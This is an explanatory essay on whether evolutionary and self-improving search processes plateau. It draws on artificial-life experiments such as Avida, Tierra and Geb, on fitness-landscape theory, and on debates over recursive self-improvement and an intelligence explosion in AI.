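# Whether self-improving search plateaus, and what that implies for recursive self-improvement in AI

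## What does the question ask?

Researchers have run evolution inside computers since the 1950s. In a typical artificial world, short programs copy themselves with occasional errors, and the faster copiers crowd out the slower ones. From Tierra, a well-known early example, onward, these worlds have tended to produce a burst of improvement and variety, and then very little that is new. Wiser, Dolson and colleagues (2018), in *The Boundedness Illusion*, describe the pattern as rapid early change followed by stagnation, though they doubt that the stagnation is always real. Such worlds seem to lack open-ended evolution, which Taylor, Bedau and colleagues (2016), in *Open-Ended Evolution*, loosely define as a continual stream of novel organisms that never settles into a near-stable state. Some definitions also require complexity to keep rising. The field has not agreed on a precise definition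 or on a measure.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a machine better than itself, which could then design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Nothing in Good's argument would make this improvement plateau. In artificial worlds, however, improvement nearly always does plateau, and the question is whether a self-improving AI would plateau for the same reason.

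### A search small enough to list

Both cases involve a search process, meaning any procedure that proposes variations on what it has, scores them and keeps some. Evolution is one example, and another is a programmer changing a routine, timing it and keeping the faster version. The evaluator is whatever does the scoring, such as a stopwatch, a test suite or survival.

*Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) tested every possible eight-instruction program in the software world Avida. Each position holds one of 26 instructions, which makes 26⁸, or about 209 billion, programs. They make up the search space, meaning everything the process could in principle propose, given the format of its candidates. A program's score is the rate at which it produces offspring. Only 914 programs, about one in 230 million, can copy themselves, and the rest score zero.

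Two programs are neighbours if they differ in one instruction. Every program has 200 neighbours, since each of its eight positions could hold any of 25 other instructions. The search space, the scores and this neighbour relation together form a fitness landscape. People picture it as terrain with the high-scoring programs on the peaks, which helps as long as one remembers that there are 200 possible next steps from any program.

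Single-instruction changes connect the 914 self-copiers into 41 clusters, 20 of which contain only one program. Each of those 20 programs is a local optimum, meaning it scores higher than all its neighbours, because none of its neighbours can copy itself. A search that changes one instruction at a time would get stuck there, even though faster copiers may exist elsewhere.

The clusters belong to two families, which C G and colleagues label fg and hc after pairs of instructions that recur in them. No series of single-instruction changes leads from one family to the other through working programs, and the fastest copiers are all in the fg family. Suppose a search starts in an hc cluster of 23 programs, changes one instruction at a time and discards anything that fails to copy itself. It can visit only those 23 programs, so it soon finds the fastest of them and stops improving, although better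 programs exist elsewhere. The cluster is the search's niche, the region it can reach. (In ecology, a niche is a way of making a living, and a population can similarly use up the easy adaptations to it.) Niche exhaustion is the state in which a process has found nearly all the improvements within reach and does not get to a new region.

The size of a niche depends on the format of the candidates and on what counts as one step. According to *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021), lengthening the programs from eight instructions to nine raises the number of self-copiers from 914 to 36,171, and the share in the four largest connected clusters from just under three-quarters to about 87%. C G and colleagues also evolved ten populations from each of the 914 eight-instruction self-copiers, allowing insertions and deletions so that the programs could grow. They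 gave extra processor time to any program that computed a logic function. Almost every ancestor gave rise to faster copiers, but only descendants of the fg family evolved any logic functions, so the starting point still determined what kind of improvement a lineage could reach.

### Four kinds of plateau

A flat stretch on a graph of progress has at least four possible causes, and they justify quite different forecasts.

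A search may have reached a true ceiling, meaning that the search space holds nothing better. Every finite space has a ceiling, since somebody could in principle rank all its members. Showing that a search has reached its ceiling takes either a complete listing, as with the eight-instruction programs, or a proof that no candidate could score higher. Refuting a supposed ceiling is much easier, because one better candidate is enough. Wiser and colleagues evolved ten Avida populations from the same ancestor, under the same rules, for 200,000 generations. The populations finished at ten different levels of fitness, so at most one of those levels could have been the ceiling.

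The process may instead be stuck at a local optimum, where better candidates exist but no single variation leads to one. In a digital world, an experimenter can often check this directly by measuring every one-step or two-step mutation of the current best program. If all of them are worse, the experimenter can still try a bigger jump or a fresh start from somewhere else, which may restart progress if the process is at a local optimum but can't if it has reached a true ceiling.

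Then there are gains that continue but take ever longer. Two formulas for fitness show how hard this is to recognise from a graph:

- bounded: w = 1 + at/(t + b)
- unbounded: w = (1 + bt)ᵃ

Here t is the number of generations, w is fitness relative to the ancestor (on a logarithmic scale in the Avida work), and a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. With a below one in the second formula, both curves climb steeply and then flatten. The bounded curve never passes 1 + a, while the unbounded one passes any level if the run lasts long enough.

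Wiser and colleagues tried to separate them by running the experiment for longer. The bounded curve had fitted all ten of their populations better, by a wide margin. They then took the most common program from each population and ran ten continuations of it for another 200,000 generations. In 17 of the 100 continuations, fitness rose above the bounded curve's predicted limit. These came from five of the ten ancestors. One ancestral population had spent more than 100,000 generations at nearly constant fitness, but soon after the restart, one of its continuations improved about a millionfold in a few quick steps. The other 83 continuations stayed below the predicted limits, so the experiment is no evidence that progress in Avida never ends. It does undermine the practice of inferring a limit from a fitted curve, since a finite run can refute such a limit but can never confirm it.

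The last possibility is that progress continues but the measure no longer shows it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, which examines 60 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare language models. They count a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the test seems to allow. To measure how closely the top models are tied, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, call the result R, and compute exp(−R²). This gives 1 when the two scores are equal and about 0.02 when the gap is twice its standard error. Nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated. If the top models tie well below the highest level the test seems to allow, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, which may reflect a real limit of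 current models or just a noisy test. They concede that the two are often hard to distinguish in practice.

A harder test would settle the matter, if somebody can build one, because candidates that tied on the old test would spread out again on the new one. Existing tests are already becoming too easy for AI systems. METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person, reported in its *February 2026 progress report* that even its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated. A forum post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (early 2026), describes the effect on measurements of one model, Claude Opus 4.6. The best estimate of the task length at which it succeeded half the time was 12 hours, but the upper end of the confidence interval was 60 hours, because there were so few tasks it could not do.

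When a measure can no longer distinguish better candidates from worse ones, the effect depends on whether it is used only to track the search or also to select candidates. If it is used only for tracking, progress continues but doesn't show up in the measurements. If it is also used to decide which candidates survive, the search itself stalls because better candidates are no longer favored. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Who evaluates the evaluator*, observed this with AI agents that edit their own code and keep whichever version scores higher. Under a fixed evaluation procedure, a long search reached a point where every candidate looked about the same, and it stopped making progress.

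### Degrees of self-improvement

"Self-improving" covers at least three different things. In the mildest case, a fixed procedure produces better and better results. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms do this, and so do systems in which a language model suggests changes to programs and a test selects which to keep. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) sets such systems apart because, however good the programs become, the agent does not rewrite the machinery that improves them.

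A system can also change its own improvement procedure without its gains compounding. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of a program that optimises other programs for speed, applied to its own source code. As an illustration, the first pass might make it 20% faster, the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. The optimiser now runs faster, but it still uses the same optimisation techniques, so it stops improving once it has made all the changes to its own code that those techniques allow.

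In recursive self-improvement, by contrast, each gain also makes the system better at finding further gains. Yampolskiy calls this strong self-improvement and both of the milder cases weak self-improvement. Below these he places self-modification, such as a computer virus rewriting itself to escape detection without becoming better at anything. He expects weak self-improvement to make the easy gains first and then meet diminishing returns. He writes that truly recursive improvement is theorised to avoid diminishing returns.

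If freedom from diminishing returns is part of the definition, then recursive self-improvement cannot plateau, and the dispute becomes whether any real system would qualify. A more useful definition leaves the size of the returns open. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, isolates the assumption on which Good's argument rests and calls it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, capability doubles in a little over seven generations. But Chalmers also considers a series in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. That process is still recursive, because each gain helps to produce the next, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

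In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) frames the same issue as the return on reinvested thought. He compares this return to k in a nuclear pile, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above one and dies away if it is below one. In his sketch of the case for a value below one, the "intelligence fizzle", most search spaces are exponentially vast and the easy finds are soon gone, which is close to the warning from artificial life. If an amount of work w returns only log(w) in improvement, reinvesting that improvement barely helps. With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round returns 6.908 and the second 6.915. Yudkowsky does not hold this view himself, and he spends much of the paper defending the prospect of explosive growth.

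Yampolskiy knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement in 2015. *Hyperagents* (2026) counts the Darwin Gödel Machine as one, at least in programming. In that system a coding agent edits its own code, and the improved agent makes the next round of edits. The gains can compound only if the test selects for the skill that self-editing requires. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 recent papers and classified systems mainly by their evaluator. They call improvement against a fixed outside standard "bounded", and they reserve "open-ended" for systems that also alter the standards or the machinery of improvement and have no fixed outside anchor. Nearly everything in the survey is bounded.

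### The argument by analogy

Written out in steps, the warning from artificial life runs as follows.

1. Evolving programs in artificial worlds improve quickly at first and then plateau.
2. The cause is niche exhaustion. Short runs and worn-out measures do not explain the pattern away.
3. Niche exhaustion arises from features common to search processes in general, so it is not a quirk of small artificial worlds.
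4. An AI that improves itself is a search process with those features. Its power to change its own improvement procedure does not exempt it, because good changes to the procedure are also things it must search for, and they also run out.
5. The improvements within its reach would run out before they added up to an intelligence explosion.

Therefore recursive self-improvement in AI will plateau without an intelligence explosion.

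Premise 2 is less secure than it looks, given the results when Wiser and colleagues let their populations evolve for longer. Evolution in nature is an obvious challenge to premise 3, since it has continued for some 3.8 billion years and shows no clear sign of ending. Most of the controversy concerns premise 4. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, stresses that biological mutations are random, whereas AI systems could design their successors deliberately. Chalmers suggests that a designer can spot a promising region of the search space from a distance and jump directly to it.

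Premise 5 gets less attention, but the argument depends heavily on it. Chalmers accepts that physics limits intelligence but sees little reason to think humans are near the limit. If a self-improving AI levelled off only far above human ability, the first four premises could all be true and Good would still have been right about what matters most. A false premise wouldn't prove Good right either, because his argument needs the proportionality thesis, and returns on AI design could shrink for reasons unrelated to evolving programs.

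## Why does local search slow down?

A search can slow down even if nothing is wrong with it and better candidates remain. In the simplest case, blind guessing, each try is an independent draw from the same distribution of scores. Call a try a record if it beats all earlier ones. The nth try is equally likely to hold any rank among the first n, so it is a record with probability 1/n. The third try, for example, is a record with probability 1/3. As *A record-driven growth process* (2008) points out, the shape of the distribution makes no difference, because only the order of the scores matters.

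Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of records in n tries:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

That is about 7.5 records in a thousand tries and 14.4 in a million, so the last 999,000 tries add only about seven records, fewer than the first thousand. Records become rarer because the score to beat rises, while each try remains equally likely to reach any given score.

The formula gives the number of improvements but not their size. Progress slows only if improvements don't grow enough to make up for becoming rarer. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n tries averages n/(n + 1), so late improvements add almost nothing. But if the chance of scoring above x is 1/x for any x above 1, the best score grows roughly in proportion to the number of tries, because improvements get larger as they get rarer.

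### Climbing one step at a time

Most searches create new candidates by varying ones they already have. Local search looks only at the neighbours of the current candidate. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, analysed a simple version called the adaptive walk. It tries neighbours at random, moves to the first better one, and stops when no neighbour is better. They began with an uncorrelated landscape, where each candidate's score is a separate random draw, so a good candidate's neighbours are no better on average than any other candidates.

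Suppose the walk starts from the worst candidate, so all D of its neighbours are better. The first neighbour it tries ranks, on average, halfway up the landscape, so about half of that neighbour's own neighbours are better. Each later step covers, on average, half the remaining distance to the top, so the share of better neighbours falls to a quarter, then an eighth. Each time the share halves, the expected number of tries needed to find a better neighbour doubles, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. After k steps, about D/2ᵏ better neighbours remain. This number falls below one after roughly log₂ D steps, so the walk usually ends around there, and the last step takes about half of all the tries.

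A protein chain of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours, because each position could hold any of 19 other amino acids. There are 20¹⁰⁰ such chains, yet on an uncorrelated landscape a walk from the worst one would average at most about 11 steps.

This is an upper estimate, because it treats every step as an average one. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to the top by a random fraction that averages 1/2, but over many steps the distance typically shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7, per step. The mean length for binary sequences with L sites is therefore closer to ln L, the figure given in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (Nowak and Krug, 2015). With 1,000 sites, that is about 7 steps instead of 10. The same paper gives an average of only 1.72 steps on large landscapes for a greedy walk, which checks every neighbour and moves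 to the best. The greedy walk still ends higher than the random walk, so stopping early is not a sign of a poor search.

Walks end this soon because uncorrelated landscapes are full of local optima. A binary sequence of N sites scores higher than all N of its neighbours with probability 1/(N + 1). With 20 sites, nearly 50,000 of about a million sequences are local optima. Letting the search change up to two sites at once cuts the number to about 5,000, but each sequence then has 210 neighbours to check instead of 20.

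Kauffman and Levin also considered much longer jumps. On most real landscapes neighbours have similar scores, but a jump that changes enough parts lands on a candidate whose score is unrelated to that of the starting point. A search that makes such jumps can reach any candidate, so it never gets stuck, but it is back to guessing blindly. Kauffman and Levin estimated that the wait would again double with each improvement, giving about log₂ G + 1 improvements in G generations. They simulated this with model gene networks, changing half of the connections in each mutant, and the results closely followed the predicted curve. At that rate, ten further improvements take about a thousand times as many generations.

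### Parts that interact

Real designs usually lie between the uncorrelated landscape and one where every part can be improved separately. Kauffman's NK model covers this range. A candidate has N sites, each set to 0 or 1. Each site contributes a score between 0 and 1 that depends on its own state and the states of K other sites. The score for each combination of these states is drawn at random. Fitness is the average of the N scores.

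If K is 0, each site has a better state regardless of the others, so the landscape has a single peak. A random starting point has about half of its sites wrong, so the walk takes about N/2 steps, as *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* (2007) notes. If K is N − 1, changing any site redraws every site's contribution, and the landscape is uncorrelated. For values of K in between, a change that helps one site may harm others that depend on it. So as K rises, local optima become more numerous and walks get shorter. *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) describes this as a passage from a single-peaked "Fujiyama" landscape to "badlands".

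When K is 0, sites don't interact, and the peak averages about 0.67 because each site takes the higher of two random draws. According to *On Sexual Selection* (2021), peaks rise at first as K increases from zero, then fall as it grows further. A little interaction gives each site more combinations to choose from without creating too many conflicts. When K is close to N, each candidate's fitness is an average of N draws that share almost nothing with its neighbours', and these averages cluster around 0.5. With 100 sites, their standard deviation is about 0.03, so a walk that ends in the top 1% of all sequences has reached only about 0.57. Much better sequences exist, but the walk samples too few sequences to find them.

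The length of the walk also depends on how the interactions are arranged. Suppose 1,000 sites form 100 separate blocks of ten, and sites interact only within their block. A formula from Nowak and Krug gives a mean walk of roughly 230 steps, compared with about 7 if all 1,000 sites interact. Each added block adds steps, so a design that can grow by adding fairly independent parts keeps gaining room for improvement.

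### Moving sideways

Two candidates in the NK model almost never have exactly the same score, but ties are common in biology. For example, an RNA molecule's function depends largely on how it folds, and many different sequences fold the same way. Sequences that are equally fit and connected by single mutations form a neutral network. *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* reports that these networks extend through large regions of the search space.

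A population can drift along a neutral network without losing fitness. Its neighbours change as it drifts, and eventually one may be fitter. *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces* (2018) calls this "drift and switch": the population accumulates neutral mutations until one member mutates into a fitter form, which then takes over. As a result, fitness stays flat for a long time and then jumps. Populations also cross a neutral path, even a narrow one, much faster than a valley, where every intermediate form is worse. *Chance and Necessity in Evolution* even argues that, with enough neutrality, the idea of a trap loses its relevance.

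A search may still be able to improve even when no single mutation of its best program scores higher. If some mutants score the same as the best program, several of these neutral mutations in a row may lead to an improvement. The search can follow such a path only if the evaluator keeps mutants that tie, and finding the improvement may take a long time because neutral drift has no direction.

### Peaks too far away to reach

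The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev argued in the journal *Genetics* in 2019 that on some fixed landscapes no evolutionary process can reach even a local peak in polynomial time, according to the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*. This challenged biologists' common assumption that a population on a fixed landscape soon reaches at least a local peak. Polynomial time means that, for n sites, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². Computer scientists use it as a rough boundary for what is feasible. A number of steps that grows like 2ⁿ soon exceeds any time available.

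Three sites are enough to show how a climb can become so long. Give these eight sequences the scores 0 to 7, in order:

000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100

Each sequence is a neighbour of the next, so a search may climb through all eight before it reaches the only peak, 100, even though that peak is one step from the start. With 30 sites, the same construction allows a climb of more than a billion steps. A greedy search would go straight from 000 to 100.

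Harder landscapes have no such shortcut. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, proved that they exist in the NK model when K is 2 or more. From some starting points, every uphill path to a peak takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, where c is a positive constant. He also described landscapes with a single peak that can be reached from anywhere in at most n uphill steps. Even there, a search that takes random uphill steps will almost certainly need a time that grows exponentially with the cube root of n.

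On such landscapes, progress slows even though there is always a better neighbour. Reaching the peak takes so many steps that, if the total gain is limited, the average step must be tiny. According to Oxford's summary, the strength of selection can then decay as a slow power law while fitness grows effectively without bound, which is consistent with long-running experiments on bacteria. This kind of plateau differs from niche exhaustion because most of the improvements are still ahead.

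These proofs concern worst cases. Walks on randomly generated NK landscapes are short, so hard landscapes must be unusual among them. Kaznatcheev chose worst cases because he saw no good evidence for the random distributions that biologists usually assume. But there was little evidence for his hard landscapes either. As of 2013, biologists had measured complete landscapes only for sequences of six sites or fewer.

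Later work narrowed down which landscapes can be hard. In *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019) drew a graph linking every two sites that interact. If each site has two states and the links form a tree, with no loops, then every climb is short, at most 5,050 steps for 100 sites. Even fairly simple loops can allow exponentially long climbs. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) attributes long climbs to searches that explore regions far from the peak almost exhaustively. On some landscapes, a search can avoid this by choosing steps at random, keeping track of which sites it has already changed, or changing many sites at once.

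Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, built landscapes where every strict local search takes exponentially many steps from one particular start. Each landscape is a chain of linked groups of eight sites. An algorithm that is given which sites interact can solve such a chain efficiently without climbing. It works along the chain group by group, and for each possible setting of the sites that connect to the next group, it stores the best score so far.

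So a searcher that understands the structure of its problem can sometimes escape a slowdown that no hill-climber could avoid. An AI that redesigns itself might benefit from this, but it would not escape every slowdown. Kaznatcheev's 2013 paper also proves that finding a local optimum in the NK model with K = 2 is PLS-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for a whole class of local-optimum problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. If they are right, no procedure can find a local optimum in polynomial time on all of these landscapes.

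### What the models hold fixed

Nearly all of these results assume a fixed landscape, a fixed way of varying candidates, and a search that doesn't learn where to look. Whether the results apply to self-improving AI depends mainly on whether these assumptions hold for it.

Kauffman and Levin warned that real fitness landscapes shift, because environments change and an organism's fitness may depend on which other organisms are around. Such a shift can turn a peak into a slope, so that improvement resumes even though the search method has not itself improved. A new task or new kind of hardware could do the same for an AI system.

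A search may also start improving again if the permitted steps change. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, one possible step is to swap two cities in the order of travel. Another is to rearrange the links between cities, which can produce routes that a single swap cannot, so a route that no swap can shorten may still be shortened this way. A system that can change its own improvement procedure can therefore escape a local optimum, provided it finds the right change.

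If a searcher could learn where to look, the time it takes to find a better neighbour would no longer depend only on the share of neighbours that are better. This kind of learning is impossible on an uncorrelated landscape, where one score carries no information about another, but most real landscapes have some structure. Suppose that only one neighbour in a thousand is better. A blind search needs about a thousand tries to find it, while a searcher that can rule out 99% of the bad ones in advance needs about eleven. But if the share of better neighbours keeps halving at each step, the second searcher will also need about a thousand tries after six or seven more steps. To keep the waiting time constant, it would have to improve as fast as the problem gets harder, letting through half as many bad candidates at each step.

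## What happened when artificial worlds were left to evolve?

Most of the models above keep the landscape fixed. In an artificial world it usually shifts, because a change in one lineage may make new improvements possible for its competitors, whose changes may do the same in turn. If a shifting landscape were enough to prevent a plateau, these worlds should have kept producing new things.

### Tierra

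The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra around 1990. It is a shared block of computer memory in which short programs compete for space and processor time. Ray wrote the first program by hand. It is 80 instructions long and does nothing except copy itself. Going by the descriptions from Ars Electronica, a digital-arts organisation, and from Ray (1995), it works like this:

1. The program finds its own beginning and end in memory and works out its length.
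2. It reserves a free stretch of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the reserved space, one instruction at a time.
4. It releases the copy, which starts to run as a separate program, and returns to step 2.

Random bit flips and copying errors cause mutations. Once the memory is full, a routine called the reaper deletes old or faulty programs to make room. Ray set no other goal, so a program becomes common if it makes many copies of itself before the reaper deletes it.

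Much shorter programs soon evolved, since they take less time to copy. The smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. Other programs became parasites. A Tierran program finds its own routines by searching for labels, which are groups of four instructions that serve only as markers, and it may find a matching label in a neighbour instead. A parasite has no copying routine and runs its neighbour's. Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2002) analysed a run of 6 billion instructions in which a parasite only 45 instructions long appeared after about the first 2 million. Ray also saw hosts that resisted parasites, hyper-parasites that took processor time from other programs, and clusters of hyper-parasites that could reproduce only by cooperating.

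After this burst, novelty became rare. According to *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra*, most of the diversity in a run appears at its earliest stage. Standish sorted the programs from his run into 26 kinds by their behaviour. Seventeen appeared in the first 7% of the run, and none in the next 2 billion instructions. The other nine appeared after that, the last at 5.1 billion instructions.

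### Longer but not more complex

In Ray's earliest runs, every program got the same amount of processor time, which favours short programs. Standish made his run size-neutral by giving each program time in proportion to its length. Programs then grew from 80 instructions to 526 within the first 1.4 billion instructions of the run.

To find out whether the extra code did anything, he needed a measure of complexity that ignores padding. Each position in a Tierran program holds one of 32 instructions. If a program has length ℓ, and ω programs of that length behave in the same way, its complexity is

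C = ℓ − log₃₂ ω

An 80-instruction program with 32²⁰ equivalents has a complexity of 60, meaning that about 60 instructions' worth of its code matters. Adding ten junk instructions would give it 90 instructions and 32³⁰ equivalents, so its complexity would still be 60. Standish treated two programs as equivalent if they got the same results in one-on-one contests against the other kinds in the run. There were too many equivalents to count, so he estimated their number mainly from programs up to two mutations away. Even this took nearly eight years of processor time, spread over many machines.

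Complexity did not increase. The ancestor program that Ray wrote by hand had a complexity score of about 70, higher than any of the other 25 kinds. The nine kinds that appeared late scored between 26 and 44, including one that was 397 instructions long.

Standish cautioned that the run was not especially long and that the scores depend on what one counts as behaviour. Standish's follow-up, *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, varied how strongly the allocation of processor time favoured short programs. When short programs had a slight advantage, a program nearly twice as complex as the ancestor appeared within the first 50 million instructions of a 10-billion-instruction run. Another program more complex than the ancestor appeared at 4.1 billion instructions, and only simple ones originated after that. This was a small pilot study, but it shows that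 Tierra can support more complex programs than it usually evolves, so the earlier run had not reached a true ceiling.

### Rewards for harder tasks

Avida, which Chris Adami's group modelled on Tierra, lets experimenters reward programs for doing something besides copying themselves. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues gave Avida programs extra processor time for computing any of nine logic functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, EQU, compares two binary numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their digits agree. The programs have only one logic instruction, NAND, and must apply it at least five times to compute EQU.

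EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations that were also rewarded for simpler functions. Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU in another 50 populations, and none evolved it. The first programs to compute EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but those parents already contained much of the machinery, which had evolved because it earned rewards for simpler functions. No particular simpler function was essential. When only EQU is rewarded, its peak in the fitness landscape is surrounded by a wide flat region that a population has to cross by undirected drift. Rewards for simpler functions give that region a slope.

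Standish credits this approach with producing the rise in complexity that Tierra lacked. But the list of rewarded tasks also limits that progress. Once a program computes all nine functions, it can improve only by computing them faster. A longer list would allow more progress, but someone has to write it. Avida therefore shows that programs can evolve much greater complexity when the experimenter chooses which tasks to reward, but leaves open whether an artificial world can generate such tasks itself.

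### Counting what persists

The Avida experimenters knew which ability they were looking for. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, wanted a test that needs no such knowledge and works for fossils as well as programs. They reasoned that useful innovations tend to persist. Every component of the system, such as a genotype or a family of species, gets an activity counter, which rises by one for each time step in which the component exists. They then compute three statistics:

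- Diversity is the number of components present.
- Mean activity is the average of their counters.
- New activity is the sum of the counters that have only just reached a level suggesting usefulness, divided by diversity. It is positive if useful innovations are still arriving.

If three genotypes have existed for 10, 20 and 60 steps, diversity is 3 and mean activity is 30.

Some genotypes last a long time by luck. To allow for this, Bedau and colleagues paired each run of their test system with a "neutral shadow". Whenever an agent was born in the real run, a randomly chosen member of the shadow population reproduced, and whenever one died, a random member of the shadow died. The mutation rate was the same in both. Nothing in the shadow can persist because it is well adapted, so they subtracted the shadow's activity from that of the real run and attributed the remainder to adaptation. They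 then defined three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2: bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3: unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded |

Total activity is diversity multiplied by mean activity, so in class 3 it keeps growing because diversity does.

A quantity counts as "unbounded" here only if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, does not shrink towards zero. One that grows like ln t or √t therefore counts as bounded, even though it eventually passes any level. Class 2 thus includes both systems that have stopped growing and systems whose growth keeps slowing but never stops, the two cases that Wiser and colleagues tried to tell apart in Avida.

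The test system was Echo, designed by the computer scientist John Holland. Its agents collect resources, fight, trade and mate, and copy themselves once they have gathered enough. Bedau and colleagues varied the mutation rate, the frequency of interactions and a tax on resources. Very high or very low mutation rates put Echo in class 1, as did rare interactions combined with a low tax. Moderate mutation with frequent interactions and a higher tax put it in class 2. Echo never reached class 3, but two collections of fossil data did, one covering 7,111 families of all kinds of organism and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. The number of families rose over more than 500 million years despite several mass extinctions.

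The contrast is weak evidence about whether life or Echo is better at producing new forms. Bedau and colleagues had no neutral shadow for the fossils and argued instead that a badly adapted family would probably have died out before leaving a trace. They also acknowledged that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which exaggerates the rise. The larger problem is that Echo cannot contain more genotypes than agents, and its limited supply of resources caps the number of agents. Its diversity was bound to level off, however good it was at producing new genotypes. Echo reaches its limit quickly, while life has not yet reached Earth's, which is vastly larger.

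### Geb

Bedau and colleagues suspected in 1998 that no existing artificial system was in class 3. Geb was the first system to pass the test, as Channon reported in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006). Its agents live on a small grid. Each has a neural network that grows according to instructions in its genes and takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. An agent can turn, move forward, and reproduce with or kill the agent in front of it. There is no list of tasks and no score, so whether a gene spreads depends on what the other agents do. Channon observed agents following, fleeing, fighting and mimicking one another.

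Geb passed in a way that the original table left out. Total activity can grow without limit even when diversity is bounded, as long as useful genes stay in use and new ones keep arriving. Channon also found that the neutral shadow drifts away from the real population during a long run, which makes it a poor comparison. He fixed this by resetting the shadow to match the real population at regular intervals and correcting each gene's counter separately. Geb passed the revised test too. Stout and Spector then tried to get systems that were plainly not lifelike to pass, and failed.

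Passing the test does not mean that the agents keep getting more complex. Channon examined this separately in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019). He measured an agent's complexity by the number of different genes that help build its network, and recorded the most complex agent in each run. The length of the world's sides, which caps the population, and the maximum number of neurons per agent both limit this number. He tried side lengths from 10 to 80 and neuron limits from 20 to 160, with 20 runs for each combination.

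When Channon raised only one of the limits, complexity levelled off. When he raised both, it kept rising, but only logarithmically. The results closely fit the formula

complexity ≈ a + b × min(ln L, ln M)

where L is the side length, M is the neuron limit, a and b are fitted constants, and a smooth curve replaces the sharp corner of the minimum. Each doubling of both limits adds the same amount. Ten such additions would take a world about a thousand times as long on each side, with room for about a million times as many agents. Some of Channon's runs already took years.

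So Geb is a counterexample to the claim that every artificial world runs out of adaptive novelty, but not a promising route to great complexity. Channon writes that evolving anything comparable to nature in a feasible time will almost certainly require complexity to grow faster than it does in Geb. Geb's returns resemble the logarithmic ones in Yudkowsky's sketch of a fizzle. Its agents' behaviour is also hard for a person to interpret, so the evidence for continuing innovation comes from gene counts rather than from a long series of observed new behaviours.

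### Novelty, size and complexity come apart

In Geb, genes kept changing while the complexity of the agents stalled. In more recent worlds, too, some measures kept changing while others stalled, and in some of them the contrast was sharper.

*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) studies a grid on which any connected patch of coloured cells counts as an organism. When two patches compete, a hash function gives each a score, and the winner is copied over the loser with some errors. A hash function turns any input into an arbitrary but repeatable number, so similar patches get unrelated scores. The scores form Kauffman and Levin's uncorrelated landscape, except that patches can be any size and the search space grows with them.

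On grids up to 300 cells wide, organisms settled at two or three cells and stayed that size for 20,000 steps. The number of different patterns kept rising with no clear sign of levelling off, but that doesn't require any innovation. With 1,000 cell colours, as in the standard version, there are 4 million possible two-cell patterns, enough for new ones to keep appearing for a very long time.

On larger grids, though, one structure grew to tens of thousands of cells and took over in about half or more of the runs. It succeeded mainly because of its size. The program chooses competitors by picking two occupied cells at random, so a structure that covers 10% of the occupied cells takes part in 19% of contests and gets more chances to be copied. Scores tended to fall as sizes rose. On small grids, the edges cut off growing structures before they could take over. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined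 opposite edges together, 29 of 30 runs ended in runaway growth, including nearly all those on small grids. Size is therefore a poor measure of complexity here, because it would make runaway growth look like a dramatic escape from a plateau.

In *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024) let 40 populations evolve in DISHTINY, a simulation of multicellular life, for 101 sessions of three hours each. They studied one closely because its cell groups had an unusual asymmetrical shape, so it may not be typical. Ten distinct body forms appeared in this lineage. To measure complexity, they disabled an organism's instructions one at a time and counted those whose loss made it less fit. The count peaked at 48 around session 39, then levelled off and declined.

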